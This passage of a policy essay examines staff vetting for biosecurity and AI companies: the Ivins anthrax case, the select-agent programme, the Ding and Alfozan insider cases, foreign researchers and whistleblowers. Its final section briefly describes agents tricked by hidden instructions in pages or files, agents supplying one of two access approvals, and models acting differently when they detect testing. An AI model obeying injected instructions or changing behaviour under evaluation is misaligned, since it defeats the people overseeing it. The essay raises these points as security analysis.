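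The behavioural panel thought the records supported the FBI's conclusion, but it was not fully independent. Its chairman, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, was a longtime FBI consultant who had himself proposed the panel, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*. Some of Ivins's colleagues still believed he was innocent. Saathoff said this was because Ivins had hidden his obsessions so well, which may be right, but the same explanation could be given if Ivins were innocent.

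### What one case can show

If Ivins sent the letters, the case shows that a respected scientist with a security clearance can carry out a biological attack, which is a good reason to guard against insiders. It is much weaker evidence that psychological screening would catch the next attacker, because the panel looked for warning signs in the past of a man the FBI had already named. It had no comparison group of scientists with similar histories who never hurt anyone. If 5% of the 8,902 people with approval in 2024 had such a history, a rule that excluded them all would remove about 445 people. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that none of the panel's members believed in a "bioterrorist profile".

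Ivins's conduct seems a better warning sign than his diagnosis. An employer can act on burglary, password theft or a plot to poison someone without assessing the employee's mental health, but Ivins's employers apparently didn't know about most of these.

A rule against working alone might have done more than any of this, and it would make sense even if Ivins was innocent. The Justice Department's account depends on him having the laboratory to himself for hours at a time. A second person in the room would have made the alleged crime much harder to commit, whatever his state of mind, and the rule would have placed the same small burden on everyone.

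### What the rules cost

The best study of whether the laws of 2001 and 2002 hindered research is by M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010. They compared research on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after the laws. They counted papers, authors and collaborations, and compared the number of papers with the research funding awarded. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital germ that is not a select agent.

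The field grew by most of these measures. After 2002 it produced more papers a year, had more authors and more collaboration between institutions, and did not become concentrated in a few dominant laboratories. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased in Ebola research but decreased in anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria. Authors also left the field faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

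Each paper cost roughly two to five times as much as before.

Not all of this can be blamed on the rules, let alone on staff screening. Franz gives the US biosecurity budget as $137 million in 1997, and says the government spent $14.5 billion on biodefence from 2001 to 2004. When funding rises that fast, some of it goes on equipment and on newcomers who take years to publish. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable increase, so using it as a control cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the money. The rules also required inspections, locks, inventories and paperwork, so background checks were probably a small part of the cost.

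Some laboratories destroyed their collections of germs. Iowa State University destroyed its decades-old anthrax collection in October 2001, before the new laws, because it did not want to pay for guarding it. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale wrote in 2010 that other laboratories had destroyed theirs in response to the rules. This made theft less likely, but scientists lost strains they might have needed later, for example to trace the source of an attack.

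More recent figures are ambiguous. The Federal Select Agent Program counts 105 organisations that withdrew from 2015 to 2024, but the three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the materials. New applicants can wait years. Of the 15 applications officials reviewed in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, including two in 2019. Some of that delay may be because applicants were still building or fixing their laboratories.

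### Why the advisory board opposed a national programme

After the FBI named Ivins, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether every laboratory with select agents should have a reliability programme like the military's. The board advised against it in 2009, in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*. It found little evidence that such programmes could predict who would become dangerous. It also thought they would heavily burden research institutions and could drive scientists away from work on vaccines and treatments. Laboratories already had the FBI check and their own hiring procedures.

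The board preferred to strengthen what it called a culture of responsibility, in which senior scientists set an example and staff feel able to raise concerns. It also suggested shortening the list of select agents or ranking them by risk. The government took up the second idea but did not entirely accept the first. In 2010 President Obama ordered officials to identify the most dangerous agents and set reliability standards for people who handle them, which led to the Tier 1 checks.

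Franz, who served on the board and had commanded the Fort Detrick laboratory from 1995 to 1998, similarly argues for trust and good leadership over more regulation. He recalls a scientist there whose virus unexpectedly became resistant to the treatment under test. The scientist told him, a small group discussed the risks, and they destroyed the experiment without anyone ordering them to. Those scientists behaved responsibly, but Ivins worked in the same laboratory throughout those years, so a culture of trust is not enough to reveal a person who hides what he is doing.

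Universities and the FBI also tried cooperation. At a meeting in February 2012, they concluded that regular communication could reduce security risks and help the United States keep its lead in research. A second meeting that September covered how institutions review risky experiments. *Bridging Science and Security for Biological Research* (Berger, 2012) warns that scientists and security officials who work separately may overestimate or underestimate the dangers. The FBI paid for the meeting, and the report records a discussion, not the official position of the bureau or the universities. It gives little guidance on vetting staff, though a scientist who has met the local FBI agent may find it easier to call about a concern with a colleague.

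### Why a clean record proves little

The programme's record looks good. Registered laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses in 2024. Eight of the losses resulted from poor record-keeping, and the laboratory later found the missing material in the ninth. According to the annual report, work with select agents in these laboratories has not killed any laboratory worker or made anyone outside ill since 2003.

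That record depends partly on which strains the rules cover. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died after catching plague from the weakened strain he was studying, which the rules exempted. The record also provides little evidence about carelessness, which background checks do nothing to prevent. In 2015 the Defense Department found that an army laboratory in Utah had for years been sending dozens of other laboratories live anthrax in samples that were supposed to be dead.

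The larger problem is that attacks by laboratory staff were very rare even before screening. If there would be one every 30 years on average without screening, the chance of no attack in the 21 years from 2003 to 2024 would be about 50% (e^(−21/30) ≈ 0.50). Screening that prevented half of all attacks would raise that chance to about 70%, and screening that prevented every attack would raise it to 100%. A clean record would therefore be only twice as likely with perfect screening as with useless screening, so it is weak evidence of whether screening works.

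Twenty-one years without an attack would not be surprising even if attacks happened once every ten years on average, because the chance of seeing none in that time would still be about 12%. A theft may also go unnoticed, because someone who takes a tiny sample and grows more at home leaves no obvious gap in the inventory. Laboratories adopted screening together with better locks, inspections and stricter rules on transfers, so even a clear fall in attacks would not show which measure had worked.

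None of this means that screening fails. Officials could learn more by studying events that happen more often, such as unauthorised entry, missing samples and warnings from colleagues, and by comparing laboratories that adopted the Tier 1 checks with similar ones that did not. They would need to interpret the results carefully, because a laboratory with better reporting may appear to have more problems.

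### What carries over to AI

The select agent programme covers a list of named materials in registered rooms, and officials can change the list with some precision. A rule from the US agency for animal and plant health (APHIS, 2024) removed five pathogens from the list, effective January 2025. Three were species of *Brucella*, the agents that laboratories had most often registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. People who work only with those species no longer need the FBI check. An AI version could list the weights of particular models and the computers that hold them, but dangerous methods would be much harder to list.

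Copying is a problem in biology too. Elisa Harris explains in *Dual-Use Threats* that counting stored germs is an unreliable safeguard because a small sample can grow into a large supply.

Model weights are even easier to copy, but computers can record every attempt to read a file. Companies can also limit how fast data leaves a building, while a laboratory can't put a similar limit on a test tube in somebody's pocket. A model with a trillion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Sending it over a connection limited to 100 megabits per second would take about 44 hours, which gives a security team time to notice.

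These measures don't stop methods from spreading, because a researcher can remember how a training technique works and explain it to a new employer. The select agent programme offers no model for preventing this. It governs who may hold agents such as anthrax, but scientists who lose access keep their knowledge.

The register of people with access, the regular renewal of checks and the duty to report losses would transfer most easily to AI. The military practice of suspending people temporarily without blame could also be useful. The biology programme covers fewer than 9,000 people, which is not hugely different from the number an AI programme might need to cover if it included only people with access to the most dangerous systems.

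The grounds for exclusion would need more thought. An AI law that copied them word for word would exclude a harmless Iranian researcher on a temporary visa and an engineer with an old fraud conviction. It would also admit a Chinese spy with a clean record, because China is not on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism.

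## Staff vetting at AI companies

No AI company has publicly reported losing a model's weights to one of its staff. The two best-documented insider cases concern a Google engineer who copied technical documents and an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device, which he denies. Both men would probably have passed a record check when they were hired.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, when a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The files described the hardware and software in the data centres where Google trains large AI models. By April 2023 he had uploaded more than 2,000 pages to his personal Google Cloud account. He also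 founded an AI company in China while still working at Google, and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

The indictment describes how he avoided notice. He pasted material from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. In December 2023 a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work while he was in China. Google detected an upload that month and questioned him. He said he had only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google did not learn until after he resigned that he had pitched his company to investors in Beijing.

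In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. The seven trade-secret counts stand, and each carries up to ten years in prison. The court had scheduled his sentencing for 1 September. By October he was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

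Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, about 19 months passed between the first upload and the one that Google noticed. This raises doubts about Google's security at the time, since a trained spy would presumably have been harder to catch.

### The listening device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), security cameras had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan on several dates near the room, which he was not authorized to use. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, had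 worked for OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI then dismissed him.

Prosecutors say an OpenAI employee was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture, and that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). The FBI arrested him days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket.

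His lawyers say he bought the ticket more than two weeks before the alleged installation, because the family planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had an interview for American citizenship scheduled for November, according to *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026).

Prosecutors have charged him only with intercepting, or trying to intercept, private conversations, not with espionage or stealing trade secrets. The charge carries up to five years in prison. The judge refused bail in October but granted it on 24 November, on a $1 million bond, and said the government had "no spy story" at that point, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

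The defence says prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation is over, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial should start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage.

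### Which checks might have caught them

The table assumes, for the sake of argument, that the allegations against Alfozan are true.

| Check | Ding at Google | Alfozan at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Records and references at hiring | Probably useless, since the thefts began three years later | Probably useless, since he had a decade of work in American technology companies |
| Full security-clearance investigation at hiring | Probably useless, for the same reason | Might have raised his ties to Saudi Arabia, which many harmless immigrants share |
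| Yearly check on outside jobs and job offers | Could have found his Chinese company, but only after most of the copying | Could have found the Saudi recruitment effort, if he had disclosed it |
| Monitoring of file transfers | Caught him in the end | Could have caught the uploads to Dropbox |
| Cameras, door records and room searches | Could have exposed the borrowed badge | Found the recorder and pointed to him |

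Alfozan had already passed several checks. He attended MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, and worked at Meta before OpenAI, according to *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026). The US government had made him a permanent resident in 2020, which normally involves an FBI check of fingerprints and records.

The checks most likely to have worked all came after hiring, and most of them monitored what staff did. But honest engineers also commonly talk to recruiters and save work files to personal accounts, so these warning signs have the same base-rate problem as psychological tests.

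Limits on data transfers could delay the theft of a large model by many hours, but they would hardly affect someone like Ding. If each of his 2,000 pages took up 100 kilobytes, they would total 200 megabytes, which a connection limited to 100 megabits per second could send in 16 seconds. To stop a theft of documents, a company has to restrict who can open them.

### What companies do now

AI companies say little in public about what their background checks involve. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the *Financial Times* it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Anthropic has also recruited people from American intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and closed-off areas in its offices. At Meta, even senior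 vice-presidents need permission to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports figures from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks workforces.

| Company | Counterintelligence hires in 2024 | In 2025 | In 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
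| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. At the top rate, Anthropic's 33 recruits would cost only $16.5 million a year, so money is unlikely to hold back a leading company. Some of the increase may reflect how fast the companies have grown. The figures also do not separate recruits who vet colleagues from those who deal with outside threats.

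Companies have not always claimed that they could stop a determined insider. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 for the release of Claude Opus 4, it required two people to authorise access to model weights and limited how fast data could leave its systems. It openly said that its security standard did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders who already had, or could request, lasting access to the systems that process the weights, although these are the people best placed to steal a model.

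OpenAI employees raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board for years, five people told reporters (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Anyone with access to the main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain model weights. In August 2026, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to a person familiar with the matter.

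Fake applicants are a different problem, which checks before hiring ought to solve. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that people had applied for its jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do so. An ordinary record check may not stop them. In July 2024 KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff in security, revealed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. He had passed four video interviews, a background check and reference checks by using an American's stolen identity and a doctored photograph. The company's software detected malware being loaded onto his new laptop, and staff cut the laptop off within about half an hour. Meeting him in person and comparing him with his documents might have exposed him earlier, and would have been far less intrusive than a psychological test.

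### What the European code asks

The closest thing to a public standard is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drew up and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

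That chapter covers the most capable models and asks developers to protect them against insiders in four main ways:

- Check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who have access to unreleased model weights, or might reasonably get it, and of those who could reach the systems that control access.
- Train staff to recognise and report insider threats.
- Run models inside isolated environments, so that a model cannot copy itself out.
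- Examine training data for signs of tampering.

A company may use other methods if they achieve the same aims. The code does not specify what a background check must include, and it does not mention polygraphs or personality tests. It ties the checks to access, much as the select agent programme does in biology.

The code's advice on background checks focuses on weights, but Ding stole documents about chips and software, and the recorder at OpenAI could have captured only conversations. A company could follow that advice fully without ever checking an engineer in either position. The code also calls for companies to inspect sensitive sites for unauthorised people and devices, which would have been more useful at OpenAI.

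### How security experts ranked vetting

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, in *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), asked experts what would do most to make AI more secure. The paper is mainly the work of researchers at RAND, a policy institute, and Irregular, an AI security company. They first interviewed senior people in AI, cybersecurity and government to gather ideas. Fourteen participants from industry, government and civil society then scored the most promising ideas at a workshop, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out.

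The ideas were ranked by importance, which was the average of the experts' ratings, and by cost-effectiveness, which combined importance with the effort required and how much other people were already doing. Government-supported background checks for staff in sensitive posts ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states ranked first for importance, and a shared library of security guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness.

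Tenth place is weak evidence for or against vetting. Only 14 people scored the ideas, so if one or two had changed their minds, vetting might have moved several places up the list or dropped off it. Ideas also scored better if few people were working on them, and vetting may have made the list partly for that reason. In the scoring, "cost" meant effort, coordination and difficulty, which may leave out harm to the people vetted, such as loss of privacy.

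The section on vetting proposes borrowing from the system the US government uses for staff who handle secrets. Investigators would look at a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug and alcohol use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media. Some people might take a polygraph. Several levels of clearance would determine who could access model weights and other sensitive systems. The company would repeat the checks periodically or when someone's access changed. A milder version would use selected parts of the process, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a formal clearance.

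Gekker and colleagues argue that ordinary commercial checks cannot reveal whether someone is vulnerable to blackmail or has worrying foreign contacts. That is plausible, but they do not show that the government's methods can identify the few people who would act on such pressures. The evidence on polygraphs is discouraging. Even a thorough investigation in 2019 would probably have cleared Ding, one of their two main examples. Their advice to restrict each person to the information they need, and to keep checking after hiring, fits his case better.

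Three authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI companies, and two of them own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND had independent reviewers look for signs that these interests had affected the results. The interests have little direct bearing on background checks, which neither company appears to sell. They matter more for some of the other measures on the list, such as standards for security testing, which came second for cost-effectiveness.

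### Who could require vetting

American law does not appear to impose a general duty on AI companies to vet their staff. Gekker and colleagues point to Section 1627 of a defence bill for 2026 as a possible model. Congress passed a version of this section in December 2025. It directs the Defense Department to write security requirements for its AI contractors, including protection against insiders, but these apply to a company only through its military contracts.

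The government normally grants security clearances only for jobs that involve classified information, so an AI company with no classified contracts cannot get its engineers cleared. Congress could allow it, but the new cases would add to an already long backlog of investigations.

The system also restricts clearances to American citizens, with rare exceptions, and this restriction would matter far more in AI than in most defence work.

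### Foreign researchers

Many of the best AI researchers in the United States come from other countries. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Where people went to university is only a rough guide to their citizenship. The first 11 recruits Meta announced for its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were all immigrants, and seven had been born in China, according to the *New York Times*.

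Supporters of excluding some nationalities worry mainly about coercion. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and a government can threaten a researcher's parents even if the researcher is loyal to the employer. No test of character would detect that risk in advance. A ban is also easier to administer, since employers can check nationality much more easily than motives.

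Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that American laboratories can keep recruiting the world's best researchers and still protect national security if they vet people according to risk. The laboratories might ask about undisclosed payments, current ties to a foreign army, or close relatives within reach of a hostile government, and look harder at people with more access. Americans would have to answer the same questions, which seems sensible because foreign intelligence services have often recruited Americans.

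But risk-based vetting can become a nationality test in practice. If having parents in China counts as a serious risk, most Chinese researchers will fail, however carefully the company words its policy. Companies can limit this by treating family ties as a reason for extra support and closer monitoring, and denying access only on evidence about the individual.

Exclusion can also strengthen the country it is aimed at. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The United States withdrew his security clearance in 1950 on suspicion that he was a communist, held him under partial house arrest and let him leave in 1955 for China, where he led the missile programme. Under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department prosecuted a number of academics and later dropped several of the cases. Yu Xie and colleagues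 (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 61% had thought about leaving the country. Anxious scientists may have been more likely to respond, and those who had thought about leaving may not go. A Carnegie Endowment study found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked in the United States in 2019, 87 were still doing research there in 2025.

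That last figure gives some support to both sides. It suggests that most such researchers want to stay and work for American institutions, which is a strong reason not to drive them out. It also means that any exclusion rule would affect people the laboratories already depend on.

Citizenship rules would also have missed some of the people they were meant for. American export rules generally treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, but they exempt permanent residents like Alfozan. He might have become a US citizen within months and been eligible for a security clearance.

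### Vetting and whistleblowers

Staff who warn about danger can look much like the staff vetting is meant to catch. They are unhappy with their employer, collect documents, and may talk to outsiders. Officials who train companies to spot insider threats often list grievances among the warning signs. A security team that reads staff messages to find spies will also find out who has talked to a journalist or a regulator.

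OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 shows how hard it can be to tell an employee who is a security risk from one who is raising security concerns. Aschenbrenner worked on a team that studied how to control very capable AI. By his account, he wrote a memo saying the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies, and sent it to some board members after a serious security incident. He says managers were unhappy that he had gone to the board, and that the company gave him a formal warning. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking. He says the supposed leak was a document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive.

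OpenAI said that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with much of what he had since said about its work. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because they have not seen the document or the company's investigation. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employer may have a valid rule against sharing documents and enforce it more strictly against somebody it finds troublesome. The reports in 2026 that several colleagues had voiced similar worries about security make his warning look more reasonable, but they do not show why he lost his job.

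Former OpenAI employees also risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. After *Vox* revealed this in May 2024, OpenAI apologised and released most former employees from the agreements.

Compulsory vetting could make such disputes worse. Someone fired by one company can usually work for another. But if every leading laboratory required the same clearance, a manager who reported a critic as a security risk might end that person's career in the field, and the evidence might be secret. The problem would be most serious if the government ran the system and the critic had complained about work for the government.

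As safeguards, people outside the employee's chain of command could decide on access, and the employee could appeal to someone outside the company. The law could also bar vetters from holding a report to a regulator against anyone. The EU code already asks signatories not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks, and California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Neither rule gives much protection to someone who sends documents to a journalist or an outside researcher.

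### Leaders, outsiders and AI agents

Vetting programmes mostly examine employees, who do not decide what a company builds or how quickly. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. If he is right, the decisions that most expose a company's secrets are made by executives in whose records vetting would find nothing wrong.

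Executives can also be targets. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. Huang disputes that she was a Chinese agent. Nvidia's board found no sign that company secrets had leaked and reinstated him less than two weeks after he resigned. Security officers have difficulty investigating the person who runs their company. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, wants companies to give staff a way to intervene when the boss will not listen. A rule making the board or a regulator responsible for vetting executives would be one way to do this.

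Vetting staff does not stop theft by outsiders. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details of its technology. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models online. Outsiders can also imitate a model without stealing its weights. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to ask Claude millions of questions and train their own models on the answers.

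AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are a newer gap in staff vetting. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. So a growing share of the work involving unreleased models is done by systems that cannot be vetted by checking criminal records, finances and relatives.

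Agents also make a human insider more dangerous. OpenAI's main code store was once so large and confusing that it may have deterred some thieves, but an agent can now search it quickly. According to a court filing, Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. An outsider could also hide instructions in a web page or file and trick an agent into following them with the access of the vetted employee who started it.

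The rule that two people must approve access to model weights is weaker if an agent can give one of the approvals. An engineer who controls the agent could in effect approve his own request. Companies can prevent this by requiring both approvers to be human, but this slows down work that agents would otherwise do overnight.

The closest equivalent to staff vetting for an AI agent is testing it before giving it access, though a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Limiting what each agent can open and recording everything it does is safer. Both are easier with software than with people and raise no comparable privacy problem. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted seem to have had similar priorities, since they ranked rules for what agents may do third in importance, well ahead of background checks on staff.
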